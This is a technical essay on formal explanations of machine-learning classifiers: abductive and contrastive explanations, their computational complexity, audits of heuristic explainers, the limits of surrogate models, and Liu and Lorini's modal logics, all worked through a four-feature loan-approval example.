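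One pass is enough because fixing extra features never destroys a guarantee. If x1 is necessary while the other three features are fixed, it is still necessary when fewer are fixed. For a contrastive explanation, the algorithm starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the decision can still change.

Checking whether some features guarantee a decision doesn't require a solver if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the decision. The loan target is monotonic, since an extra asset never turns an acceptance into a refusal. To test whether x1 and x4 guarantee acceptance, it is enough to check the worst case, 1001, where x2 and x3 are 0. Marques-Silva gives the example of a student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project. The final score is the project mark or 0.3 × quiz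 + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, whichever is higher, and an A requires 9. Even with 0 for both homework and the project, the student would score 9, so the quiz and the exam guarantee the A.

In a decision tree, one lists the features that keep the applicant off each path to a different decision. Suppose a tree for the loan target tests x1, x2, x3 and x4 in that order, and two of its paths lead to refusal. Feature x1 keeps applicant 1111 off one of them, and x2, x3 and x4 keep the applicant off the other. These two lists are the contrastive explanations, and their minimal hitting sets are the abductive explanations.

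| Model | Cost of one abductive explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time, if each prediction takes polynomial time |
| Random forest | hard in theory, but practical in 2022 for forests with thousands of nodes |
| Neural network | about one solver call per feature, and each call is NP-hard |

(An NP-hard problem has no known algorithm that is fast in every case, though solvers often do well in practice.)

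Marques-Silva disputes the common view that decision trees are self-explanatory. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, one path tests five squares although two of them guarantee the result. Abductive explanations also showed that a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis predicts the disease for every patient over five years old who lives in a rural area, even those without symptoms.

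### The smallest explanation

Finding the smallest abductive explanation is harder than finding one from which no feature can be removed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises the known results. Finding the smallest is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂ᴾ-hard for neural networks. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there a choice such that, for all cases, something holds?" Here the choice is a small set of features, and the cases are all possible values of the other features. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation is easier. It takes polynomial time for decision trees, but is still NP-hard for neural networks.

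The points model is a case where the smallest abductive explanation is easy to find. Applicant 1111 scores 6 and needs 4, so the score can drop by 2 points without changing the decision. Freeing x2, x3 or x4 lowers the score by at most 1 point each, and freeing x1 lowers it by up to 3. One frees the features with the smallest possible drop first, until the 2 points are used up, and the explanation is then x1 and one of the other three.

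Neural additive models have the same structure, except that a small neural network computes each feature's contribution. For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) contrasts explanations from which no feature can be removed with the smallest explanations. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, report that the smallest explanation can be found with a number of solver queries proportional to the model's size. But they prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again once features interact, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features.

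They also identify two ways around this. The first is to use a model whose interactions are sparse enough that the features fall into small separate groups. Treating each group as a single feature then still gives the smallest explanation. The second is to demand a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if the same free feature takes different values in different parts of the model. The resulting guarantee is always true, but the explanation may include more features than necessary.

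The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. Refaeli and colleagues trained a sparse model on the German Credit data and compared their method with two versions of the deletion algorithm, one using a fixed order and one choosing the order by sensitivity:

| Method | Average share of features in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest explanation | 31.3% | 216 seconds |
| Deletion in a fixed order | 66.3% | 3,064 seconds |
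| Deletion ordered by sensitivity | 54.8% | 1,620 seconds |

All three methods explain the same model, which classified 72.5% of the test cases correctly. The explanations guarantee the decision only for changes of up to 0.1 in the other features. Still, they show that an explanation may be long because of the order of deletion rather than the model.

### Checking popular explainers

An auditor can also use exact reasoning to test explanations from other methods. Anchors, for example, samples inputs to find a few feature values that nearly always go with the decision. The auditor fixes those values and uses a solver to search for an input with a different decision. If there is one, the explanation doesn't guarantee the decision. If none exists, the deletion algorithm can start from the explanation and remove any features the guarantee doesn't need. LIME and SHAP produce feature scores, so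 the auditor first has to turn these into a set of features.

Marques-Silva cites several such checks, on boosted trees and binarised neural networks, and concludes that popular explainers often give unsound explanations. In one case, an explanation of why the model refused a loan application also fitted an application that it accepted. These checks date from 2022 or earlier and used models that are small by today's standards, so we can't infer from them how often explanations of current models fail.

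This weakness comes from sampling. Suppose an explainer gives proof of income as the reason the target accepts 1111, and tests this on ten random applicants with proof of income. Only one of the eight possible inputs, 1000, is a counterexample. The chance that all ten draws miss it is (7/8)^10, or about 26%, whereas a solver always finds it.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a similar problem with images in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They look for a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classification when a fixed value replaces all the others. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a widely used image network, to answer "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number), the answer changed to "eft", a young newt, so the first set was not sufficient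 against every background.

However, failing the audit doesn't always mean a method is flawed. Anchors is meant only to give a rule that usually holds, and a list of scores comes with no guarantee of sufficiency. The audits mainly show that readers shouldn't treat such explanations as guarantees. Refaeli and colleagues still describe LIME, SHAP and Anchors as largely heuristic, because they typically depend on sampling, local approximations or assumptions about how inputs vary.

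### Long explanations and probable ones

An explanation that has to hold for every possible input may need a lot of features. Marques-Silva acknowledges that formal explanations are often too long for people to take in. The usual remedy is to accept a set X if it makes the decision sufficiently probable:

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ≥ δ

When δ = 1 and every input is possible, this is the original guarantee. If all 16 loan inputs are equally likely, an input with proof of income has a 7/8 (0.875) probability of acceptance, so {x1} is a probabilistic explanation for accepting 1111 when δ = 0.85. It is shorter than {x1, x2}, but it is the same as the surrogate's rule "accept if x1", which wrongly accepts 1000.

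Like output fidelity, the probability depends on who applies. If a third of all applicants have the feature values 1000, the probability for {x1} is at most 2/3, and the explanation fails the test.

Probabilistic explanations are also harder to compute, because fixing another feature at its actual value can lower the probability of the decision. The target refuses 9 of the 16 inputs, so the probability of refusal is 9/16 with no features fixed. For applicant 1000, fixing x1 lowers it to 1/8, although the target does refuse this applicant. The deletion algorithm relies on extra features never weakening an explanation, so it may return a probabilistic explanation with unnecessary features. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a probabilistic explanation from which no feature can be dropped is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which finding a strict one takes polynomial time.

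They also show that the problem gets easier if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining a single decision. For each input x, one computes the probability that another input with the same values on X gets the same decision as x, and then averages these probabilities. For {x1} in the loan example, the average is 57/64, or about 0.89. Adding a feature never lowers the average. For any model, even a black box, one can therefore find in polynomial time a set from which no feature can be removed without the average falling below the required threshold, provided that the average is over a fixed data set. But such a set shows which features matter in general, not why the bank refused applicant 1000.

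### Inputs that never occur

The definition of an abductive explanation counts every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Marques-Silva gives the example of an animal classifier that has to allow for elephants with wings. The remedy is to add a constraint I that is true only of possible inputs:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → (I(x) → κ(x) = c)

Suppose that everyone with long employment also has proof of income. For 1111, x4 now guarantees acceptance by itself, because it implies x1. The abductive explanations become {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Since 0111 is now impossible, {x1, x4} replaces {x1} as a contrastive explanation.

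The shorter explanation is correct, but it no longer mentions proof of income, which the target always requires. It is also only as reliable as the constraint. If an applicant has long employment but no proof of income, the target refuses them despite the "guarantee". Marques-Silva says that such constraints are usually unknown. One could learn them from data, but the explanation would then depend on what the data contained.

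### How large a network can be

In 2022, solvers could already compute abductive explanations for random forests with thousands of nodes. Marques-Silva wrote that year that, among neural networks, such explanations were practical only for those with a few tens of neurons. Kelly and Chockler's claim that abductive explanations are effectively computable only for monotonic or linear models is too strong, because random forests are generally neither.

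Networks have since become less of an obstacle, mostly because researchers now accept weaker guarantees. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) considers only inputs that differ slightly from the original. It calculates bounds that are certain to contain the network's outputs for all such inputs, and uses them to limit how much each pixel could do to change the decision. It then frees a batch of pixels at once, as long as their combined effect is too small to change the decision. The method has to check the combined effect because two features can be harmless to free separately but not together. For applicant 1110, one can free either x2 or x3, but freeing both allows 1000, which gets a different decision.

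On a convolutional network for traffic signs, *FAME* took an average of 7.4 seconds and kept about 322 features, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried ResNet-2B, a compact image network with five convolutional and two linear layers, on which exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. *FAME*'s repeated refinement freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure.

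An explanation that keeps more than half of the image doesn't tell a person much. The guarantee also covers only changes of at most 2/255 in the free pixels. For a loan model that takes savings as an amount, a comparable guarantee would cover applicants with slightly less money, but not those with none. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) keeps the original definition for neural networks, so the free features can take any value in their range. Explanation sizes and computation times aren't comparable between the two kinds of guarantee.

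Kelly and Chockler's method needs only queries and takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a far larger network. They prove that their causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones in their setting, but their basic version tests a set of pixels against just one masked background, so the choice of mask matters. If "masked" means 0 in the loan example, masking every feature of applicant 1000 gives 0000, which the target also refuses. The explanation is then the empty set, but the abductive explanation is {x2, x3, x4}.

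For language models, solvers have so far checked much narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. The result holds for 1,280 specified prompts. It shows what one part of the model does, but not which words in a prompt guarantee the output.

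When the target model is too large or its inner structure is unavailable, one can compute the explanation on a surrogate. But Boumazouza and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold for the target model.

### Whose explanation it is

None of these definitions takes the user into account. For 1111, {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4} are equally good, but an applicant who is about to change jobs would probably rather hear that income and savings are enough. Researchers usually prefer the smallest set, which doesn't help here because all three have two features. Marques-Silva describes algorithms that instead list explanations one after another, so a person who doesn't accept the first can ask for the next.

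In epistemic logic, someone who knows the target's rule but sees only some of an applicant's features knows the decision exactly when those features include an abductive explanation. Ana sees only income and savings, so she knows the decision for 1100 but not for 1010, whose only abductive explanation is {x1, x3}. Abductive explanations therefore measure how much a person who already knows the rule needs to see. Modal logics of classifiers can express both the case where the rule is known and the case where it is unknown.

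An applicant usually doesn't know the rule and may misread a correct explanation. Someone who hears "the bank accepted you because you have proof of income and savings" may wrongly conclude that savings are necessary, when a guarantor could have replaced them. Giving the contrastive explanations too would prevent this mistake. {x2} isn't one of them for 1111, because losing the savings alone wouldn't change the decision.

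### Properties that can't all hold

One can list the properties that any good method of explanation should have, rather than start with a definition, and ask which of them are compatible. Amgoud and Lorini (2022) present ten such properties, called axioms, in *Explaining Explanation*. The success axiom requires every decision to have an explanation, and the coherence axiom requires the explanations of different decisions to be consistent with each other.

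One example is a table of seven days that records when someone went hiking. The person hiked on every vacation day and no other day, and had a meeting on exactly the non-vacation days. From this table, one might explain a day without hiking by "not on vacation" and a day with hiking by "no meeting". But a day with neither vacation nor a meeting would fit both explanations, so at least one of them must be wrong.

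Amgoud and Lorini prove that no method that chooses its explanations from the prime implicants can satisfy both Success and Coherence. They present this as a limit of LIME, Anchors and statistical approaches in general. At first sight, the limit also seems to apply to abductive explanations, which are prime implicants too.

The difference is which inputs the explanation has to cover. The hiking explanations are correct for the seven days in the table, and they conflict on a day that isn't among them. An abductive explanation in the original sense covers every possible input of a known classifier. If one set of values guaranteed "accept" and another guaranteed "refuse", no input could have both sets of values, because the classifier gives each input only one decision. Such an explanation also always exists, since the values of all the features together guarantee the decision. So the conflict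 arises when a method has only a sample of inputs, as it does when the classifier is a full black box.

With only a sample, a method can't guarantee both Success and consistent explanations. It can drop Success and offer no explanation when the data don't support a consistent one. It can also use background knowledge, one of the features of the new methods that Amgoud and Lorini describe. For example, if this person always has a meeting when not on vacation, the conflicting day can't occur and the method can keep both explanations.

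## When a reason found in the surrogate holds for the target

Another way to avoid contradictory explanations, when a method has only a sample of the target's decisions, is to fit a surrogate to the sample and compute abductive explanations for the surrogate, whose decision can be computed for every input. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that such explanations always exist and never contradict each other. But they explain the surrogate's decisions, and an applicant wants to know the reason for the bank's decision.

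### True premises and a false conclusion

Getting from one to the other takes an inference:

1. The surrogate agrees with the target on most inputs.
2. The reason guarantees the surrogate's decision.
3. Therefore, the reason explains the target's decision.

Inferring that a reason found in the surrogate holds for the target is common in practice. According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a surrogate that is similar enough to an opaque model "can be interpreted in its place". In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool for querying decision trees and say they must assume high fidelity when the tree is a surrogate.

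In the loan example, both premises are true of applicant 1111. The surrogate "accept if x1" agrees with the target on 15 of the 16 inputs, and proof of income guarantees that the surrogate accepts. But proof of income doesn't guarantee that the target accepts, because the target refuses 1000. The first premise is about all 16 inputs, while the second is about the eight with proof of income, and the only disagreement is among those eight.

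A local surrogate with perfect fidelity can fail in the same way. The surrogate "accept if x1" agrees with the target on 1111 and the four inputs that differ from it in one feature. But the reason "proof of income" also covers 1000, which differs from 1111 in three features and so lies outside this set.

Perfect fidelity on a sample doesn't guarantee that a surrogate's reasons hold for the target either. Amgoud and colleagues point out that for any data set, some decision tree agrees with the target on every item, if necessary by overfitting. Their example is a set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. All the animals that give milk are mammals and all those with feathers are birds, so the reasons "gives milk" and "has feathers" conflict for an imaginary animal with both. A tree fitted to the data tests for milk first. It explains the antelope by "gives milk" and the crow by "gives no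 milk and has feathers", which can't conflict because no animal fits both. But the tree classes the imaginary animal as a mammal only because of the order of its tests, and the target might class it as a bird.

Amgoud and colleagues call the choice of surrogate "essentially an arbitrary choice". They prove that any consistent set of explanations that fits the data is correct for some surrogate that agrees with the target on all the data. Suppose a bank's sample contains only two applicants, 1111, who was accepted, and 0000, who was refused. The rules "accept if x1", "accept if x2", "accept if x3" and "accept if x4" all have perfect fidelity on this sample, but each gives a different reason.

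### How wrong the reason can be

Fidelity over all inputs, rather than a sample, does limit the error. Suppose there are n yes/no features and all 2^n inputs have equal weight. If the models disagree on a share ε of the inputs, they disagree on ε·2^n of them. A reason that fixes k features covers 2^(n−k) inputs, a share 2^(−k) of the total. Since the surrogate makes the same decision on all of these, the reason fails for the target exactly where the two models disagree. At worst, all the disagreements are among the inputs that the reason covers, so

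error ≤ min(1, ε·2^n / 2^(n−k)) = min(1, ε·2^k)

In the loan example, ε is 1/16 and k is 1, so the error can be at most 1/8. The error equals this bound, because the target refuses one of the eight applicants with proof of income.

The bound gets weaker quickly as the reason gets longer:

| Features fixed | Share of inputs covered | Largest error at 99% fidelity | Largest error at 99.9% fidelity |
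|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 100% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 100% | 100% |

With 99% fidelity and seven fixed features, the bound is useless because the reason covers less than 1% of the inputs, and the surrogate and the target could disagree on all of them. Keeping the error of a ten-feature reason below 5% would require a fidelity of about 99.995%. Adding features therefore makes a reason more likely to hold for the surrogate, but it also makes the surrogate's overall fidelity less informative about that reason.

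Real inputs aren't all equally likely, but the same argument works for any distribution. If the reason covers a share p of the applicants, its error is at most ε/p. This bound follows from the weighted average that Burger uses to split overall disagreement by region.

This is a worst case. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the error would be ε no matter how many features the reason fixed. But a simple surrogate's mistakes often cluster, for example where a feature it ignores makes a difference. In Burger's experiment near the boundary between two classes, the surrogates disagreed with the target an average of 74% less often than a constant guess would have over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% less often close to the inputs being explained.

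### Checking the reason on the target

To show that a reason found in the surrogate also holds for the target, it is enough to prove that the two models agree on every input the reason covers. But the surrogate makes the same decision on all these inputs, so proving agreement there is the same task as proving that the reason guarantees the target's decision. A surrogate can therefore help find a reason, but it doesn't make it easier to prove that the reason holds for the target.

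If one can only query the target, an exact check takes 2^(n−k) queries. For "proof of income" it takes eight, one of which reveals the problem with 1000. With 50 features and seven fixed, it takes almost nine trillion. A solver with a full description of the target may be faster, but the check is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Marques-Silva suggests a weaker claim, the localised explanation, which guarantees the decision only for inputs within a certain distance of the original. For the input 1111 and a distance of one change, "proof of income" is a correct localised explanation of the target's decision. The surrogate's agreement with the target on all five inputs within that distance is enough to prove it. Any explanation given to the applicant would have to state this restriction, because "you need only proof of income" is still false.

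Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. One draws random inputs from those the reason covers and queries the target on each. If the reason fails on more than 5% of the inputs it covers, the chance that it holds on 59 random draws in a row is below 5%. Lowering the failure limit to 1% takes 299 draws. These numbers don't depend on the number of features or the size of the target. They apply only when one tests a single reason on fresh inputs. Someone who tests twenty bad reasons may well find one that passes by luck.

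The result also depends on the choice of inputs. When Burger generated variations on census records by adding random noise, about 73% of the variations broke physical constraints, such as the rule that capital gains can't be negative. A reason that passes a test on such inputs may still often fail for real people.

The probabilistic guarantee has to be about the target, because if a reason makes the surrogate's decision 95% probable, the target's probability of making the same decision could be lower by as much as ε·2^k.

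Contrastive explanations are much easier to check, because they require only that some change alters the decision. For applicant 1100, the surrogate "accept if x1" gives {x1} as a contrastive explanation. One query confirms that the target refuses 0100, so this applicant would not get the loan without proof of income. The surrogate can also miss explanations. The applicant would not get the loan without the savings either, but checking the surrogate's explanations would not reveal this.

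### What the accuracy and trustworthiness operators can check

ATCTL's accuracy and trustworthiness scores for "accept" are both 1 at state 1111, even though the reason fails. The scores don't reflect this failure because each starts from a single state, while a reason covers many states.

Checking every state that the reason covers avoids this problem. The surrogate accepts all eight applicants with proof of income, so its trustworthiness for "accept" is 1 at each of them exactly when the target surely accepts that applicant too. It is 0 at state 1000. ATCTL has no single formula for "trustworthiness is 1 wherever x1 holds", but its algorithm already lists the states where a trustworthiness formula is true. The reason holds for the target if that list includes all eight applicants.

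One formula is enough if we add a state to both chains that leads to each of the eight inputs with probability 1/8. From this state, the surrogate reaches "accept" with probability 1, but the target reaches it with probability 7/8, so trustworthiness is 0. For the reason "proof of income and savings", the new state would lead to four inputs, and trustworthiness would be 1. Requiring a hitting probability of exactly 1 caused trouble for near-certain outcomes, but it is the right requirement for testing a guarantee.

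So the operators can express the missing premise, but someone still has to check that it holds on the target's chain, and for a large network that chain is only an approximation.

### Formal explanations computed on surrogates

In his 2022 survey, Marques-Silva treats as a conjecture the idea that a rigorous explanation of a local surrogate's decision is also accurate enough for the target. He thinks this "holds great promise", but notes that nobody had yet confirmed it in practice.

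In *ASTERYX*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021) fit a random forest to the target's decisions near one input, translate the forest into a logical formula, and use a solver to list the abductive and contrastive explanations. They report that the forests generally match the target about 95% of the time.

The worked example is a neural network that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. A forest of three trees matched it on 91.66% of the inputs near the member in question, whom the forest classes as a Democrat. The printed formulas imply that two of the votes, on a physician fee freeze and on aid to El Salvador, guarantee this classification, because each settles one tree's decision and two trees out of three are a majority. This is proved only for the forest. The reason covers 16,384 possible voting records, and the fidelity figure doesn't apply to most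 of them because they are far from the original. Even if the forest matched the network on 91.66% of all possible records, weighted equally, the reason could be wrong about the network in a third of the cases it covers, since all the mismatches could be among them.

More recent experiments are fairly encouraging about average performance. State and colleagues fitted a decision tree with at most three levels of tests to XGBoost, a widely used model that combines many trees, on census data. Its fidelity was 92.1%. Instead of relying on this overall figure, *REASONX* estimates fidelity separately for each leaf of the tree, and so for each rule. If the estimate is below a threshold set by the user, it doesn't return the rule. The table compares its rules on 100 test cases with those of Anchors, which needs no surrogate:

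| Method | Required confidence | Cases with a rule | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASONX | 0.80 | 81% | 0.964 |
| REASONX | 0.95 | 70% | 0.979 |
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 0.887 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 0.930 |

At the lower threshold, the *REASONX* rules covered 61% of the data on average. For a rule with that coverage, 92.1% fidelity only ensures that the error is at most about 13%. The average error was 3.6%, far below this bound. But the comparison with Anchors favors the surrogate, because *REASONX* gave no rule for 19% to 30% of the cases, which are likely the ones where the surrogate is least reliable. An average precision of 0.979 also doesn't guarantee any particular decision.

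The same experiments show how a local surrogate can have high fidelity for a bad reason. On German credit data, local trees had a fidelity of 95.2% but yielded a contrastive rule for only 65% of cases. State and colleagues suggest that some neighbourhoods were too narrow to include any input with a different decision. In such a neighbourhood, a surrogate that always gives the same answer has perfect fidelity, but it can't show a refused applicant what to change.

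### A reason that holds is not yet a mechanism

Even a reason that holds for the target on every input doesn't show how the target reaches its decision, as the points model and the checklist illustrate. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation should also correspond to the system's internal working. It calls this descriptive accuracy and defines three versions for probabilistic classifiers.

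One can test whether a reason found in the surrogate holds for the target by intervening on the target. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines large networks trained to make predictions from tables of data. For each network, it proposes simple rules for what the network computes and requires each rule to match the network's outputs case by case. It then disables the parts of the network that the rule doesn't mention and checks whether the rule still matches. A rule that fails this test may predict the outputs well, but the network relies on something else to produce them. The test requires access to the target's internals, which surrogates are often used to avoid needing.

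### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use an explanation of a model to learn about the phenomenon the model predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. Reliability means that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to work the way the phenomenon does.

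They support this with three cases:

- **A confound that testing reveals.** Researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. These markers differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
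- **A confound that testing can't reveal.** Suppose the way patients are positioned goes with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A model that reads positioning and a model that reads signs of disease then make the same predictions, so they have the same test results. To tell them apart, one would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and someone would have to know enough about the disease to arrange or find such a case.
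- **No confound at all.** Suppose two models match the phenomenon on every input, but only one works in the same way as the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has the right one believes something true about the mechanism, but only by luck.

The second case could easily arise at a bank. Suppose people repay because they have steady wages, and everyone with steady wages also has proof of income. A model that uses only proof of income could predict repayment perfectly, and "proof of income" would be a faithful explanation of its predictions. But giving people the document without the wages wouldn't make them repay.

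Oh and Jin consider the reply that causal assumptions can be built into the model to make its structure match the phenomenon's. They accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the phenomenon, but say that the structure came from the assumptions. They are right, but this matters less than they suggest. A scientist might assume which factors affect which and learn from the model how strong those effects are. The result would depend on an outside premise, as most scientific results do, and could still be new.

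A better reply is that the third case proves less than it seems to. Oh and Jin count the "counterfactual organisation" of a phenomenon as part of its structure. If a model matches the phenomenon on every input, including inputs made by deliberately changing a feature, it correctly predicts the effect of each change, so its abductive and contrastive explanations are also true of the phenomenon. The two models in the third case have the same outputs, so they must share all these explanations and can differ only in the steps between input and output.

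This reply works for claims about what would change an outcome, but not for claims about mechanisms. It also requires the surrogate to match the target under deliberate changes, which the bank's repayment records can't establish, as the example of the document without the wages shows. Without experiments or independent knowledge of the phenomenon, the second case still stands. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work, provided the hypothesis fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested.

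A surrogate adds one more step at which the reason can fail. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the target on a share ε of equally weighted inputs, and the target is wrong about repayment on a share η. A reason that fixes k features can then be wrong about repayment in up to (ε + η)·2^k of the cases it covers. If both shares are 1/16, "proof of income", which fixes one feature, could be wrong about repayment for up to a quarter of the people who have it.

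## Modal logics of known and unknown classifiers

A surrogate replaces an unknown target with a single guess. A user who has seen only some of the target's decisions can instead consider every classifier that fits those decisions and ask which reasons hold for all of these classifiers. Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini have developed a modal logic for this situation, which builds on their earlier logic for users who know the classifier completely.

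### One operator for explanations and bias

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) sets out the earlier logic, BCL (binary-input classifier logic). A model consists of a set S of possible inputs and a function f that assigns each one a decision. Formulas are true or false at an input. For example, x1 is true at every input with proof of income, and t(accept) is true at every input that the classifier accepts.

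The main operator is [X], where X is a set of features. The formula [X]φ means that φ holds at every input in S that has the same values as the current input for the features in X. The formula ⟨X⟩φ means that φ holds at one or more of these inputs. If X is empty, [X]φ means that φ holds at every input in S.

For the bank's target at 1111, [x1, x2] t(accept) is true because the target accepts everyone with proof of income and savings. But [x1] t(accept) is false because of 1000. With this operator one can write all the usual kinds of explanation as formulas. The ones in this table are all true at 1000, the applicant whom the target refuses despite proof of income:

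| Claim about applicant 1000 | Formula | Inputs with the other decision |
|---|---|---|
| "No savings, no guarantor and no long employment" is an abductive explanation | ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4 ∧ [x2, x3, x4] t(refuse) ∧ ⟨x2, x3⟩ t(accept) ∧ ⟨x2, x4⟩ t(accept) ∧ ⟨x3, x4⟩ t(accept) | 1001, 1010, 1100 |
| "No savings" is a contrastive explanation | ¬x2 ∧ t(refuse) ∧ ⟨x1, x3, x4⟩ t(accept) | 1100 |
| With savings, the applicant would have got the loan | x2 ⇒ t(accept) | 1100 |
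| The refusal is biased, if x4 is a protected feature | t(refuse) ∧ ⟨x1, x2, x3⟩ t(accept) | 1001 |

In the first row, the [x2, x3, x4] part is the guarantee, and the three ⟨ ⟩ parts show that it fails if one drops any of the three features.

The arrow ⇒ in the third row stands for "if it were the case that ..., then ...". Liu and Lorini adapt it from the philosopher David Lewis. φ ⇒ ψ is true at an input if ψ holds at all the closest inputs where φ holds. Two inputs are closer the more feature values they share. For applicant 0000, the claim "with proof of income, the bank would accept" is false, because the closest input with proof of income is 1000, which the bank does not accept. The same claim is true for applicant 0100.

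A single feature is a contrastive explanation exactly when it is a counterfactual one, but several features together can be a counterfactual explanation without being a contrastive one. Applicant 1000 would also get the loan with both savings and a guarantor, but the pair isn't a contrastive explanation because either one alone would be enough.

The definition of bias requires a second input that differs only in protected features and gets a different decision. In Liu and Lorini's example, a bank lends to employed people who are male or own property. It refuses Alice, an employed woman who owns no property. Being female and not owning property together form the abductive explanation, and each is a contrastive explanation by itself. Alice could buy property or challenge the decision as biased, since a man in her position would have got the loan.

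A surrogate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose the law forbids our bank to consider long employment because it depends strongly on age. The target's decisions on 1000 and 1001 are then biased, since they differ only because of long employment. The surrogate "accept if x1" never uses x4, so an auditor who examines only the surrogate will find no bias, even though its output fidelity is 15/16.

Restricting the set S can also hide bias. Liu and Lorini allow S to leave out impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. If a protected feature always goes together with an unprotected one, no two possible inputs differ only in the protected feature, and the formula for bias is false everywhere. The bank could then discriminate by using either feature.

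### What the modal language adds to propositional logic

The propositional formula x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4) describes the target completely, but a claim such as "income and savings guarantee acceptance" is about the whole table of decisions. In propositional logic, one makes this claim outside the formal language, by saying that a certain formula is true in every row. BCL can express the claim as a formula, so one can negate it, combine it with others, or put it inside a larger formula about what somebody knows.

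BCL can also describe classifiers that a propositional formula can't, including those with more than two decisions and those that leave some inputs undecided. Liu and Lorini use undecided inputs to model a simple kind of training. All inputs start as "?" (undecided), the training examples get their decisions, and each remaining input takes the decision that its closest examples share, if they agree. Suppose the bank's only examples are 1111 (accepted) and 0000 (refused). The inputs with three ones become "accept", those with a single one become "refuse", and the six with two ones remain "?" because they are equally close to both examples. Of the ten inputs that now have a decision, only 0111 has the wrong one.

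Liu and Lorini prove that a short list of axioms is sound and complete for BCL, meaning that the formulas one can derive from it are exactly the valid ones. The axioms give [∅] the standard properties of "necessarily", define every other [X] in terms of [∅], and assign each input exactly one decision. A further axiom requires two copies of the same input to get the same decision. It has to list the values of all the features, which no finite formula can do if there are infinitely many features. In that case one drops the axiom, and the rest are still complete because any formula mentions only finitely many features and so can't rule out that two apparent copies differ in a feature it doesn't mention.

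The complexity results concern satisfiability, the question whether there is any classifier and input for which a formula is true:

| Formulas | Fixed finite set of features | Infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|
| only [∅] | polynomial | NP-complete |
| any [X] | polynomial | NEXPTIME-complete |

A NEXPTIME-complete problem is provably outside NP. The lower row is much harder even though one can define every [X] in terms of [∅]. The slides *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems* (Lorini, 2022) list the problem as NP-complete if [X] is only an abbreviation. The two results are compatible because writing out the abbreviation makes the formula much longer. For an X with 30 features, it takes 2^30 clauses, more than a billion.

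The polynomial results are less useful than they look because they treat the number of possible classifiers as a constant. A fixed set of features allows only finitely many classifiers, so an algorithm can try them all. With two decisions, there are 2^16, or 65,536, classifiers for four yes/no features and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Liu and Lorini believe their results are usable in practice, and they plan to translate formulas for solvers. That may well work, but the polynomial bound isn't a reason to expect it.

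### A classifier the user does not know

BCL has an extension for an agent who knows the classifier but can't see every feature. Ana is such an agent, because she sees only income and savings. For her, "knows φ" is the same as [x1, x2]φ. At 1010, for example, she knows that the target accepts if there is a guarantor.

An applicant usually has the opposite problem, since they can see their own features but don't know the rule. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), Liu and Lorini represent a black box as uncertainty about which classifier is the real one. A model now contains a set of inputs and a set of classifiers that the agent can't rule out, and a world is a pair of one classifier and one input. There are two operators:

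- □I φ means that φ holds for every input, with the classifier fixed.
- □F φ means that φ holds for every classifier the agent can't rule out, with the input fixed. One can read it as "the agent knows φ".

The order of □I and □F doesn't matter, and changing the classifier never changes the input. These principles, with the ones from BCL, give a complete list of axioms. One can still define [X] from □I, so the logic also covers people who know neither the rule nor all the features. If Ana doesn't know the bank's rule, □F [x1, x2]φ expresses what she knows.

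Liu and Lorini then distinguish objective from subjective explanations. An objective abductive explanation is one that is correct for the real classifier. It is also subjective if the agent knows that it is correct:

SubAXp(λ, c) = □F AXp(λ, c)

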